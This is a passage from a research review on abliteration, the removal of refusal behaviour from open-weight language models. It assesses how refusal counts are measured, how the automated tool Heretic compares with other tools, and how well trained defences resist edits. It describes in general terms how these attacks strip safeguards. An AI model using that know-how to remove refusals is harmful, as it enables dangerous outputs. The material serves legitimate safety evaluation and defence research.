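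The 2026 study repeated the comparison with more models and a different judge, WildGuard. Phrase matching did not find too few refusals, although Young had expected it to this time. Across 42 edited models, matching phrases in the first 100 tokens gave a refusal rate only 0.5 points higher than WildGuard's, with an interval from −1.0 to 1.9. But for a typical model the two rates differed by 7 points, with phrase matching higher for some models and lower for others.

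The near-perfect average came from two errors that cancelled. For the roughly half of answers that ended before the study's 512-token limit, phrase matching gave a refusal rate 10.4 points below WildGuard's. For the rest, which ran into the limit, its rate was 11.0 points above WildGuard's. This pattern isn't surprising, since many long answers contain a warning that can match a listed phrase, and many short ones decline in phrases not on the list.

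The two raters also agreed less after editing. To measure agreement, Young used Cohen's κ, which corrects for the matches that two raters would get by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For full answers from the 32 larger edited models, phrase matching and WildGuard gave the same label to 71.8 per cent. Phrase matching labelled 42.0 per cent of the answers as refusals and WildGuard 32.3 per cent, so they would have agreed on 52.8 per cent by chance. That gives κ = (0.718 − 0.528) ÷ (1 − 0.528) = 0.40. On the unedited models, they agreed on about 92 per cent of answers, and κ was 0.73.

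κ can be low merely because almost all the answers get the same label, but that can't explain this fall. The unedited models refused about 80 per cent of the prompts, so their labels were the more lopsided.

The 2025 and 2026 results are hard to combine into one correction because the studies used different prompts, models and judges. On full answers, the 2026 study also found more refusals by phrase matching than by the judge, but the gap was 8.4 points, compared with 23.5 points in 2025. Young also mentions an unreviewed report from a Heretic user in which phrase matching found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts and a judge model found more than 33, which is a larger gap in the opposite direction.

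### Which rater is right?

Researchers have checked both kinds of rater against hand-labelled answers, mostly outside the study of abliteration. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, a 2026 paper on biosecurity risks, two people labelled 200 answers from 32 models. Phrase matching was right about 93 per cent of the answers it flagged as refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals. Most of those it missed were indirect. Joad and colleagues compared both methods with three human labellers on XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting needless refusals. Young also gives figures from SORRY-Bench, another refusal benchmark. The table shows κ against the human labels.

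| Human-labelled answers | Phrase matching | Judge models |
|---|---|---|
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 0.54 | 0.80 and 0.88 |
| Joad and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| SORRY-Bench, as reported by Young | 0.37 | 0.61 to about 0.81 |

Phrase matching ranged from poor to quite good, but judge models did better every time. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends phrase matching for measuring needless refusals, citing work by Cao and colleagues in which it came close to three human labellers on XSTest and a similar set. But the paper also gives reason for caution with edited models. On a model that had not yet been through refusal training, phrase matching found 0.4 per cent refusals and a judge model found 3.2 per cent. The paper attributes this to such a model not reliably using the stock phrases. Abliteration may also change how a model words its remaining refusals, although nobody seems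 to have tested this directly.

Young writes that nobody has validated WildGuard on the outputs of edited models, and the 2026 study had no human check either. A second judge model, Qwen3Guard, agreed with WildGuard on the edited models with a κ of 0.82. That is somewhat reassuring, but two judges can make the same mistakes. WildGuard's labels may also fit OLMo's answers unusually well, because the developer of WildGuard made the OLMo models and trained both releases in the study partly on prompts from WildGuard's data set.

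Human labellers would also need to agree on what a refusal is. Suppose someone asks for working malware, and the model declines but explains in general terms what malware does. The judge in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) treats an answer without usable specifics as a refusal. The judge in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) is instructed not to count an answer as a refusal if it declines the main request but still offers general guidance. Both rules are reasonable for their purpose, but they would give different refusal rates for the same model. The answers on which Joad's three labellers disagreed were also half-complying.

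### Picking the winner with a noisy score

A search makes noise in the refusal count more harmful because it picks the trial with the best score, and a trial can score best by luck.

Suppose 100 trials all have a true refusal rate of 10 per cent, and you test each one on its own random sample of 100 prompts. Most will show between 7 and 13 refusals, but the lowest count will be about 3 on average. Reporting that trial as having 3 refusals in 100 would understate its true rate by a factor of about three, even though the prompts were fair and the count was correct.

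This example exaggerates the effect for Heretic, because all its trials use the same 100 prompts, so similar edits tend to get lucky or unlucky together, and because real trials also differ in quality. But the example leaves out that the search can overfit its settings to the 33 phrases as well as to the prompts. An edit that makes the model refuse in unlisted words lowers the count just as much as one that makes it comply. Young expected the selected models to show this problem, but the 0.5-point gap above indicates that on average they didn't. The problem could still affect shorter answers, where phrase matching missed many refusals.

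Comparing the winners' refusal counts in the search with their held-out refusal rates doesn't show the size of the effect in the 2026 results, because the search prompts drew more refusals even before editing. The unedited models refused 93 to 100 of the 100 search prompts, but only 56 to 90 per cent of the held-out ones. Many edited models therefore have lower refusal rates on the held-out prompts than they had in the search.

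The search's refusal counts are more informative as rankings. Across the 42 models, they had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the held-out refusal rates. But they weren't reliable for choosing between methods. Young compared the methods on each model, counting repeat runs separately, which gave 12 comparisons. The method with the fewest refusals in the search was also the best on held-out prompts in only 7 of them.

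The search is also random. Young repeated ten searches with a different random seed, and the held-out refusal rate changed significantly in all ten. The median change was 9.4 points and the largest was 25.2. A confidence interval based on the number of prompts doesn't include this variation, so two published models that differ by a few points may differ only because of their seeds.

Testing the winning trial on new prompts fixes part of the problem, because the new score doesn't benefit from the luck that helped the trial win. But if a better trial lost because of a few unlucky answers, retesting the winner won't recover it.

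### A non-refusal need not be a harmful answer

A low refusal count means only that few answers contained a listed refusal phrase. People often read it as a measure of danger, but the answers might be vague, wrong or off the subject, or they might be harmless replies to requests that only sounded harmful.

The refusal count does not measure how many of the other answers are harmful. In the 2026 study, Young checked the answers from the larger edited models that WildGuard had not labelled as refusals. A classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, labelled 75.1 per cent of them harmful, while WildGuard, which can also rate harm, labelled 55.8 per cent harmful. If those shares held for a model that refused 10 of 100 harmful prompts, about 68 of its other 90 answers would be harmful according to the HarmBench classifier and about 50 according to WildGuard.

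These shares are uncertain, partly because about two thirds of the answers that weren't refusals hit the 512-token limit, so the classifiers often scored unfinished text. The effect is probably small, because when Young cut every answer to 256 tokens, the HarmBench classifier's rate of harmful answers fell by only 1.6 percentage points. Harm classifiers can also miss harm that comes in an unusual form. Young cites a test in which rewriting harmful answers as stories raised the share missed by the HarmBench classifier from 12 to 36 per cent, and by WildGuard from 2 to 12 per cent.

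An answer can also comply with a harmful request without being useful. Young cites an experiment by David and Gervais on models for security work. Removing a single refusal direction raised the rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but raised the score on the security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.

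## Does automated search do better than expert tuning or simpler tools?

A search takes much longer than a single edit, so it is only worth running if it finds better versions of the model than a person or a simpler program would. The best-known evidence that it does comes from Heretic's own developer.

### The developer's test on Gemma 3

p-e-w writes that Heretic, running unattended with its default configuration, can produce models that "rival the quality of abliterations created manually by human experts". The evidence is a comparison of four versions of Google's Gemma 3 12B:

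| Version | Refusals out of 100 | First-token KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97 | 0 |
| Hand-made, first | 3 | 1.04 |
| Hand-made, second | 3 | 0.45 |
| Heretic | 3 | 0.16 |

All three edited versions refused equally often, but Heretic's had a little over a third of the KL divergence of the better of the two hand-made ones. If the original model were certain of its first token, Heretic's version would give that token a probability of about 85 per cent, and the hand-made versions would give it 64 and 35 per cent.

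The equal refusal counts strengthen this comparison. An edit can always get a low KL divergence by removing less refusal, but the counts suggest that Heretic's version didn't.

This comparison is still the developer's test of one model, on the two measures that Heretic's search minimises. The makers of the other two versions may have had other aims, such as long answers that read well. p-e-w produced the figures with Heretic's built-in evaluation, which probably reuses the search's prompts. If so, only the Heretic version had the advantage of being chosen for its scores on those prompts. The table also includes no test of knowledge, mathematics or coding, and a low first-token KL divergence can hide damage to all three.

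p-e-w admits that metrics are no substitute for human evaluation, and quotes three enthusiastic users. But the developer chose the quotations, and the users were praising edited versions of other models.

### Four tools on sixteen models

Young published a broader comparison in December 2025, covering four tools and sixteen chat models of roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. The tools were Heretic, DECCP, ErisForge and FailSpy's abliterator. Only Heretic builds many versions of a model and compares them. DECCP and FailSpy's tool look for the layers where the refusal direction is largest and base the edit on those. ErisForge wraps the model's layers in code that removes the direction as the model runs.

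Young ran every tool with what the study calls recommended defaults, so nobody tuned an edit by hand. The results therefore allow a comparison of automated search with simpler automatic methods, but not with expert tuning.

Young gives refusal counts and KL divergences for eight of the sixteen models, and only for the versions that Heretic made:

| Model | Refusals out of 100 | First-token KL divergence | Minutes |
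|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 2 | 0.076 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 16 | 0.043 | 59 |
| Mistral-7B | 16 | 0.317 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.056 | 33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 0.210 | 56 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 25 | 0.248 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 1.646 | 41 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 54 | 1.605 | 109 |

Only Zephyr-7B came close to the Gemma 3 result. Its developers trained it by direct preference optimisation alone, deliberately removed the safety alignment built into their training data, and warned that it was likely to produce problematic text when prompted. Zephyr may therefore have had few refusals to remove, but Young doesn't list refusal counts for the unedited models. The phrase count also treats many answers with disclaimers as refusals, which probably makes some of the other models' results look worse than they are, especially Qwen2.5-7B's.

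In the bottom two rows, the search did badly on both measures. Within one model, a higher KL divergence normally comes with fewer refusals. Across these eight models, however, Young found a correlation of 0.87 between KL divergence and remaining refusals. Without Qwen2.5-7B and StableLM-2-12B, the correlation falls to about 0.3. Young interprets the pattern as a sign that some models resist abliteration more than others, but the searches on those two models may simply have gone badly, and the table isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

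### Mathematics scores by tool

Young measured how much ability each tool cost on three models, using tests of knowledge (MMLU), common sense (HellaSwag) and school mathematics (GSM8K). FailSpy's tool drops out here because it could process only one of the three. The table gives the change in the GSM8K score, in percentage points:

| Model | Heretic | DECCP | ErisForge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | −4.47 | −0.99 | −0.23 |
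| Mistral-7B | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −18.81 | +1.51 | −0.38 |
| Mean | −7.81 | −0.13 | −0.28 |

On the other two tests, all the average changes were smaller than one point. The evidence against search in this study therefore comes from mathematics, and mostly from one model, Yi-1.5-9B, which accounts for about 80 per cent of Heretic's total loss. Without it, Heretic's mean change would be −2.31, compared with −0.95 for DECCP and −0.23 for ErisForge. On Mistral-7B, Heretic's version lost the least of the three.

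Yi's score fell from 70.89 to 52.08 per cent, a loss too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test questions. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95 per cent interval for the loss runs from about 15 to 22 points. DECCP's gain of 1.51 points on the same model is well within the noise. The interval does not account for randomness in the search, however. Young ran only one search per model, and another search on Yi might have produced a quite different edit.

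Young suggests that refusal and mathematics may share parts of the model. That could be part of the explanation but not all of it, because DECCP and ErisForge edited the same model without affecting its mathematical ability. Heretic's edit either changed a more sensitive part of the model or removed more.

The most serious weakness of the comparison is that Young doesn't report how many refusals DECCP and ErisForge removed. An edit that did nothing would have scored zero in every row of the table and looked better than any of the tools. ErisForge's changes are all so small that its edits may have been light, but well-aimed edits would look the same, and there is no way to tell which they were without the refusal counts. Young lists the problem among the study's limits and proposes that future work compare tools at matched refusal rates or matched computing budgets.

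The Yi loss also depended on which trial was chosen as the final model. The chosen trial had a KL divergence of 0.248, so the cap of 0.1 that Young used in 2026 would have ruled it out. A lighter edit from the same search might have preserved more of the model's mathematical ability but left more refusals in place. Young's follow-up paper, still in preparation in November 2026, is titled *The Selection Rule Can Reverse LLM Abliteration Tool Comparisons*.

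### Was the search too short?

Heretic ran 50 trials per model in the 2025 study. Young describes this as a typical configuration, but online documentation for Heretic lists 200 trials as the default and describes 50 as a quick test that may not find the best settings. The default may have changed between versions. If it didn't, Young ran the simpler tools in full but gave Heretic only a quarter of its default trials.

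In the 2026 study, Young ran 100 trials per search, and 34 of the 42 main searches had reached their final refusal count by trial 75. The other eight found trials with fewer refusals in the last 25, so a search that stops at 50 trials will sometimes miss a better result.

Qwen2.5-7B appears in both studies. The 2025 search ended with a KL divergence of 1.646, the highest in the table. In 2026, a search with Heretic's default direction-based method found an edit within the cap of 0.1, and the edited model refused 13.8 per cent of held-out prompts, as classified by WildGuard. The refusal figures aren't comparable, since the prompts and the rater differ. The KL divergences are much closer to comparable, and the 2025 figure is at least sixteen times the 2026 one. Young had also moved to a newer version of Heretic by then, so the extra trials may not explain all of the improvement. Either way,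 the 2025 figure reflects a poor search and not a limit of the model.

More trials wouldn't necessarily have saved Yi's mathematics, though, because the search never measures mathematics.

### Search against a fixed edit

In *WRDO*, Evseev, Solodkin and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the search by comparing Heretic with a plain version of the same edit, which uses the ordinary difference of averages and a fixed pattern of strengths across the layers. They tried the plain edit at several overall strengths on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

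The first number in each cell below is the percentage of answers to held-out harmful prompts that WildGuard labelled unsafe, and the second is the GSM8K score in per cent.

| Model | Unedited | Fixed edit, lightest | Fixed edit, heaviest | Heretic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 8 / 53 | 41 / 53 | 76 / 0.1 | 76 / 52 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.3 / 67 | 40 / 67 | 53 / 1 | 62 / 67 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 2 / 84 | 22 / 67 | 81 / 0 | 77 / 19 |

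On the two OLMo models, the search was clearly worth the time. The heaviest fixed edit ruined the models' arithmetic, while the lightest preserved it but produced far fewer unsafe answers. Heretic produced at least as many unsafe answers as the heaviest edit and lowered GSM8K scores by at most one point. This is good evidence that tuning the edit strengths matters, because Heretic and the fixed edits start from the same kind of refusal direction.

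On Qwen3-8B-Base, the search did far more damage than the lightest fixed edit. It lowered the model's score by 65 points on GSM8K and 40 on MMLU, compared with 17 and 3 for the fixed edit. The damage hardly showed in a general test of how well the model predicts ordinary text. Evseev and colleagues conclude that limiting KL divergence on harmless prompts does not protect a model's benchmark scores. They ran Heretic with its released defaults, so a deliberately shortened search can't explain this loss, as it might explain the one on Yi.

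This row may not generalise either. Qwen3-8B-Base has had no chat or refusal training, so few people would have reason to use Heretic on it. The researchers also used Heretic only as a baseline for their own method, so they had no particular reason to get the best results from it.

In a second test, Evseev and colleagues tried the fixed edit at four strengths and scored the answers with HarmBench's classifier. On Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one intermediate strength reached 77 per cent harmful answers, the same as Heretic. On the chat version of Qwen3-8B, the best of the four reached 48 per cent and Heretic reached 87. Trying four strengths by hand therefore matched the search on harmful answers for one model but fell far short for the other. The classifier doesn't test the models' abilities, so the equal scores on the Olmo model don't show that the two edits did equal damage.

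### What automation adds

The simplest benefit is that Heretic runs on many models without anyone adjusting it. In Young's 2025 study, it produced edited versions of all sixteen models, compared with eleven for DECCP, nine for ErisForge and five for FailSpy's tool.

Those totals somewhat overstate Heretic's advantage, because Young didn't try every tool on every model. DECCP never failed on a model Young tried it on. Of the five models missing from its total, Young didn't test four, and the fifth is Falcon-Mamba, which isn't a transformer. ErisForge failed on three models, Young didn't test it on three others, and its total also lacks Falcon-Mamba. FailSpy's tool depends on a software library that didn't support ten of the transformers.

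Heretic's success on Falcon-Mamba is doubtful. p-e-w wrote, in a description still current in March 2026, that Heretic did not yet support models of that type. Young gives no refusal count or KL divergence for the edited version, so the success may mean only that the program finished without an error. The number of completed runs also doesn't measure quality, since it includes the StableLM model that still refused 54 times.

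Automated search takes a modest amount of computing time. The searches in the 2025 study took 33 to 109 minutes on a data-centre graphics card, while DECCP and ErisForge needed about 2 to 20 minutes. p-e-w reports about 45 minutes for Llama-3.1-8B with default settings on an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card. In the 2026 study, which used a newer data-centre card, 100 trials on models of 22 to 32 billion parameters took a median of 18 minutes with the direction-based methods and 81 minutes with ARA.

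Checking the result properly takes longer than producing it. Young estimated that the full set of benchmarks takes 4 to 6 hours of computing for a single 7B model. Someone editing a model at home can easily run the search but has little reason to run the tests that would have revealed the loss on Yi.

The other benefit is that the user needs no expertise. According to p-e-w, anyone who can run a command-line program can use Heretic, without understanding how a transformer works. The number of published models supports this: by March 2026, people other than the developer had published well over 1,000 models made with Heretic. Some of them were probably experts who wanted to save time, but it is hard to believe that all of them were.

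It is much less clear whether search gives better results than a skilled person. The Gemma 3 table is the only direct comparison with hand-made edits that favours search, and it is the developer's own. In the 2026 study, four of eight publicly released edited models refused less than the best model from Young's searches, but those four also differed more from their originals over whole answers than Young's models did. Their lower refusal rates may mostly reflect their makers' willingness to accept more change. At least one of the eight also appears to have been made with Heretic, so the group may not be entirely hand-tuned.

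On the evidence so far, automated search does better than a fixed edit with poorly chosen strengths, but it sometimes seriously damages the model in ways its own scores don't show. No one has yet compared how much ability models lose under expert tuning and automated search, using the same models and the same refusal target.

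## Can a model be trained to resist automated refusal removal?

Developers can't update a model that people have already downloaded, so any defence against abliteration has to be in the weights from the first release. Otherwise, an attacker can edit an undefended copy instead. Most of the experiments below add defences to models that are already public, so they show what a developer could do for a future model but don't protect the existing ones.

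Some defences change how the model refuses, some spoil the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction, and others act on the harmful answer or the knowledge behind it. Researchers usually compare defences by attack success, the share of the edited model's responses to harmful prompts that a judge model labels as compliance.

### Longer refusals

Ordinary refusals are short and similar. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that this concentrates refusal in one direction, so they fine-tuned three small models to refuse at greater length. The training data combined 4,289 longer refusals written by GPT-4o with 5,711 ordinary instructions and answers. Each of these refusals gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines, then explains why.

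Abliteration cut the original models' refusal rates on harmful prompts by 78 to 80 points, from 93–100 per cent to 14–21 per cent. The retrained models all started at 100 per cent and still refused 91 to 97 per cent after the same attack.

Retraining lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points and made refusals longer. The attack damaged the retrained models more than the originals. The smallest retrained model lost another 5 points on MMLU, and its error in predicting ordinary text nearly doubled. This favours the defence, since the attacker ends up with a worse model.

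Abu Shairah and colleagues let the attacker adapt to some extent. They estimated new directions from each retrained model, tried them all, and kept the one that removed the most refusal while leaving at least 70 per cent of answers coherent. But they always removed a single direction at full strength, whereas a search also varies the strength from layer to layer. Neither of the two later comparisons that used Heretic included this defence.

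Heretic's refusal count could also be wrong for such a model, because a long overview can push the refusal past the 100 tokens that the program checks.

### Training with the refusal direction removed

Another approach removes the refusal direction from the model's internal state during training and trains the model to refuse anyway, so it has to rely on something other than that direction. Young (2026) reports that one such method, ReFAT, cut attack success from 53 to 10 per cent on Llama-3-8B. Another, DeepRefusal, which removes the direction at random during training, cut attack success by about 95 per cent.

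*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2026) simulates the attack more aggressively. Its method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), computes a direction at every layer and trains against the layer whose removal makes harmful answers most likely. ART reduced attack success from 93 to 49 per cent on a model with no other defence, and from 80 to 64 per cent and 76 to 55 per cent on models that already had one of two defences against harmful fine-tuning. The paper presents ART only as a first attempt.

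A model can pass such a test without storing refusal more robustly. Young describes a 7B model in which adversarial safety training moved the refusal signal to an earlier layer but didn't spread it over more directions. An edit aimed at the old layer would miss the signal, but a search that tries many layers could find it.

### Spoiling the estimate

A defender can also try to make the attacker's difference of averages misleading. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) rewrites a few little-used units in the model's MLP layers. Each unit measures how far the model's state lies along the refusal direction and, when that value is high, adds a large vector at a right angle to that direction. On harmless prompts, the unit adds little.

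Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts differ by (3, 0), where the first number stands for refusal, and that the decoy adds (0, 12) on harmful prompts. The measured difference is now (3, 12), so the attacker estimates a direction of about (0.24, 0.97), which is mostly decoy.

Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how much of the refusal direction such an estimate can contain. In the simplest case it is

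overlap ≤ refusal signal ÷ (decoy signal − all other signal)

where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. The example gives 3 ÷ (12 − 3) = 0.33, and the actual overlap is 0.24. The proof covers one estimate, and doesn't guarantee anything once the attacker removes the decoy and estimates again.

One run of the method takes about two minutes on a single data-centre graphics card, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the trained defences in the study. The method doesn't change the other weights, but it has to be tuned separately for each model.

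Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to shrink the difference instead of hiding it. They measure how well the refusal direction separates the two kinds of prompt:

separability = (difference between the averages)² ÷ (variance on harmful prompts + variance on harmless prompts)

If the harmful and harmless averages along the direction are 3 and 1 and each variance is 0.5, the separability is 4. If training moves the harmful average to 1.5, the separability falls to 0.25. Dividing by the variances prevents training from lowering the separability just by shrinking every value.

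INSEP repeatedly picks the prompts that are easiest to separate and trains the model to make them harder to separate. Other parts of the training objective preserve the original model's refusals and its answers to harmless requests. The model must still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but in a way that survives removal of the estimated direction.

### Interrupting harmful answers

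Circuit-breaker training, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, diverts the internal states that lead to harmful text, so the model fails to produce it even if it doesn't refuse. RepBend, a related method, reshapes how the model represents harmful and harmless material. In the 2025 comparison, Young cites work by Agnihotri and colleagues in which models trained only to refuse were the most vulnerable to abliteration, and models trained with this kind of diversion were more robust.

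### Why a search is a hard test

A search is a harder test of a defence than a single edit, because the defence has to hold against the best edit the attacker finds. If each of 200 trials independently had a 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 87 per cent. Real trials aren't independent, but that may help the attacker, because TPE concentrates on settings that did well earlier. A defence that only moves the refusal signal or weakens one estimate of it may fail, because the search also varies layers, directions and strengths.

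Muhamed and colleagues compared several defences on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the table, "direction removed" means they estimated a direction from the defended model and removed it while the model ran. The Heretic column gives the highest attack success among 200 trials. The last column gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that the defended model answered before any attack.

| Defence | Direction removed | Heretic, best of 200 | Harmless prompts answered |
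|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | 94.8% |
| Latent adversarial training (LAT) | 6.8% | 82.3% | 20.8% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 95.6% |
| Decoys | 1.8% | 18.0% | 91.6% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 98.4% |

LAT trains a model while disturbing its internal states. LAT and ReFAT look strong in the first column but give almost no protection in the second. Models trained with them also refuse the most harmless prompts. The first test changes the model as it runs, while Heretic changes the weights, so Heretic's search may not explain the whole gap between the columns. Either way, a defender who ran only the first test would have greatly overestimated the protection.

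RepBend resisted Heretic best but lowered the model's MMLU score by 3.7 points, compared with 1.3 points for the decoys. A further adjustment raised the share of harmless prompts the decoy model answered to 99.2 per cent, but attack success under Heretic also rose, to 22.3 per cent.

Muhamed and colleagues ran Heretic only on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and RepBend's success there didn't carry over easily. On Mistral-7B, simply removing the refusal direction still succeeded 81 per cent of the time against RepBend, compared with 86 per cent without a defence. Better tuning might have helped, because they tried only three to five configurations of each rival defence on Mistral-7B and four other models. They tuned the decoys for each model, and removing the direction succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time against the decoys on all six model families.

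The Heretic column shows the trial with the highest attack success, whatever its KL divergence, though a user of the tool might reject that trial for changing the model too much. This is a sensible worst case for a defender as long as the edited model still writes coherent text. With two other defences, which I left out of the table, the edited models often failed to do so.

Young also cites a study in which defences built against fine-tuning failed when the attacker searched harder for an abliteration edit.

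### Attackers who know about the defence

An attacker who suspects a defence can re-estimate the refusal direction after each removal. When Muhamed and colleagues allowed eight rounds of this, the worst-case attack success was 58 per cent for RepBend, 60 for ReFAT, 65 for the decoys and 75 for circuit breakers. ReFAT did almost as well as RepBend here but was the weakest of the five defences against Heretic, so the ranking depends heavily on the attack.

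The extra rounds also damaged the models. The undefended, unattacked Llama scored 7.89 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which tests conversation. After eight rounds, the decoy model scored 5.82, RepBend 6.17, circuit breakers 5.90 and ReFAT 4.01. A defence that fails to stop refusal removal but leaves the attacker with a worse model still has some value, though less than the figures after a single removal suggest.

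The 18 per cent decoy result comes from a version of the defence with one group of decoy units, and the 65 per cent result comes from a version with eight. If the total strength is fixed and spread evenly over k decoy directions, each direction's strength is proportional to 1/√k, so four directions each get half the strength of one. In a separate test, going from one group to four raised attack success from 10 to 27 per cent when the attack removed one direction, but lowered it from 5 to 2 per cent when the attack removed sixteen. A developer would have to choose the number of groups without knowing how many directions an attacker will remove.

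Brugere and colleagues let the attacker estimate the direction from the defended model and choose the most effective layer. Most of the prompts used for these estimates overlapped with INSEP's own training prompts, which could make the defence look stronger than it is. However, they report that the defence also held when the attacker used a separate set of prompts. They didn't test an attacker who optimises a direction against the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did with ordinary models.

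The larger gap is that neither comparison tested ARA, since both used direction-based versions of Heretic. ARA doesn't estimate a refusal direction, so a defence that spoils the estimate may do nothing against it. Young raises the general worry that such defences could become less effective as removal methods stop relying on a direction, but neither group has measured by how much.

### Low harm from a broken model

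A model that produces nonsense gives no harmful answers, so a defence can score well on attack success alone by ruining the model. Brugere and colleagues therefore also measured the quality of the answers. They trained INSEP and six published defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and ran five attacks on each. Four of the attacks edited the weights. The fifth, prefilling, starts the model's answer with an agreeable phrase and makes the model continue.

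The table gives some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The harm score, from 0 to 1, comes from a classifier. Direct answers are those that address the request. AMRA is a defence that disguises refusal by mapping it to random stand-ins.

| Defence | Harm after Heretic | Direct answers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 98.7% | 78.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.91 | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| LAT | 0.86 | 83.3% | 77.5% |
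| ReFAT | 0.85 | 98.8% | 78.2% |
| ART | 0.60 | 96.6% | 77.7% |
| INSEP | 0.17 | 99.5% | 78.3% |
| AMRA | 0.05 | 52.7% | 66.3% |

AMRA has the lowest harm score, but nearly half of its answers don't address the request. INSEP reduces harm by a factor of five with little visible damage. ReFAT and LAT again provide no useful protection against Heretic, and this finding is more convincing now that a different laboratory has repeated it on a different model.

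Brugere and colleagues rank the defences by multiplying three numbers: one minus the average harm over the five attacks, the lowest of three scores for answer quality, and the share of MMLU accuracy kept. On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP gets 0.925 × 0.936 × 1 = 0.87 and AMRA gets 0.937 × 0.527 × 0.848 = 0.42. The undefended model gets 0.47, so by this measure AMRA is worse than no defence.

Across the eight models, INSEP averaged 0.80, compared with 0.56 for the best competing defence and 0.47 for the undefended models. Every defence except INSEP scored below the undefended model at least once, and ReFAT did so on five of the eight.

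INSEP's lead probably overstates its advantage. Its designers also designed the score, and it is the only defence in the comparison with a training term against prefilling, which is one of the five attacks. The other defences ran at their published default settings, but defenders evidently need automated search as much as attackers do. When Brugere and colleagues searched over 100 versions of each of several defences on Qwen2.5-7B, the score for circuit breakers rose from 0.46, which looked slightly worse than no defence, to 0.76, which is fairly good but still below INSEP.

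### Making the answers wrong

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusal, and trains the model to prepare for this. The model should keep refusing hazardous requests until the edit, and afterwards answer them fluently but with a critical detail wrong.

The training simulates abliteration and rewards false answers while the refusal direction is missing. Other terms in the objective keep the unedited model's refusals and ordinary answers unchanged. A preliminary experiment with a harmless marker phrase shows that a model can learn conditional behaviour like this. After training under simulated abliteration, the model produced the phrase in 0.55 per cent of answers before real abliteration and in 99.98 per cent afterwards. After ordinary training, it produced the phrase in 78.31 per cent of answers before abliteration and in 0.14 per cent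 afterwards.

Russinovich then trained eight models on chemical and biological requests and ran a new attack on each. A judge model checked whether each answer contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail. For seven models, 51 to 90 per cent of answers had such a flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for undefended models after the same kind of attack. The eighth model reached only 20 per cent and failed the study's own standard.

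A user can ask the same question many times, however, and correct details may recur more often than false ones. An attacker who combined 64 answers per request recovered a fully usable procedure for 2 of 24 requests on Qwen3-14B and 15 of 24 on Qwen3.5-27B. The samples are small, so the margins of error are wide, but the result for the second model means that the defence mainly makes a correct answer harder to get. When Russinovich let the attacker check every proposed detail, the rate on Qwen3-14B rose to 42 per cent.

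The defence held up better against further training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance removed Qwen3-14B's refusals, but 53 to 65 per cent of its answers still contained a fatal flaw. The reward measured whether answers looked helpful, so false answers that looked helpful also scored well.

Russinovich required the unedited model to refuse at least 85 per cent of hazardous requests and lose no more than 2 points on GSM8K. A third limit allowed unhelpful answers to harmless requests to rise by no more than 0.10. The chosen version of the largest model came close to failing this limit, with a rise of 0.085 and a confidence interval that extended to 0.111.

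False answers can also be harmful, because a procedure that fails as written may still be dangerous to attempt. Russinovich says that safe deployment would need closer control over what the false answers contain. A toxicologist using an abliterated model for legitimate work would have no warning that its answers were false.

### Protecting refusal or removing the knowledge

Refusal training, decoys, INSEP and false answers all leave the hazardous knowledge in the weights, so an attacker who gets past the defence can use it. Retraining is one way to do that. On Llama-3.2-1B, Brugere and colleagues found that the worst abliteration attack gave a harm score of 0.146 with INSEP and 0.832 without any defence. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the scores were 0.717 and 0.727.

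Developers can instead try to remove the hazardous knowledge. Unlearning alters the model after initial training until it no longer answers questions on the chosen subject. Russinovich decided against it because earlier work had found ways to recover the supposedly erased knowledge. Filtering leaves hazardous documents out of the initial training data. Abliteration could still make a filtered model willing to answer, but the model would know much less about the subject.

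Heretic's two scores can't show this difference because neither measures whether an answer is correct. If a filtered model gave only vague or wrong answers, the search could look like a complete success.

Filtering also means that an attacker who retrains the model to restore missing knowledge has to supply that material, and someone who already has a verified procedure gains less from the model. Filtering doesn't prevent an attacker from pasting documents into the prompt.

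Filtering hazardous virology out of the training data may make a model less useful to vaccine researchers as well as to people who would misuse it, while a model trained to protect its refusals can still discuss most of virology with a student. Filtering suits narrow subjects where a few facts are dangerous. It can't do much about fraud or harassment, which need only fluent writing and general knowledge. It also doesn't help with a model that has already been trained, unless the developer retrains it from scratch.

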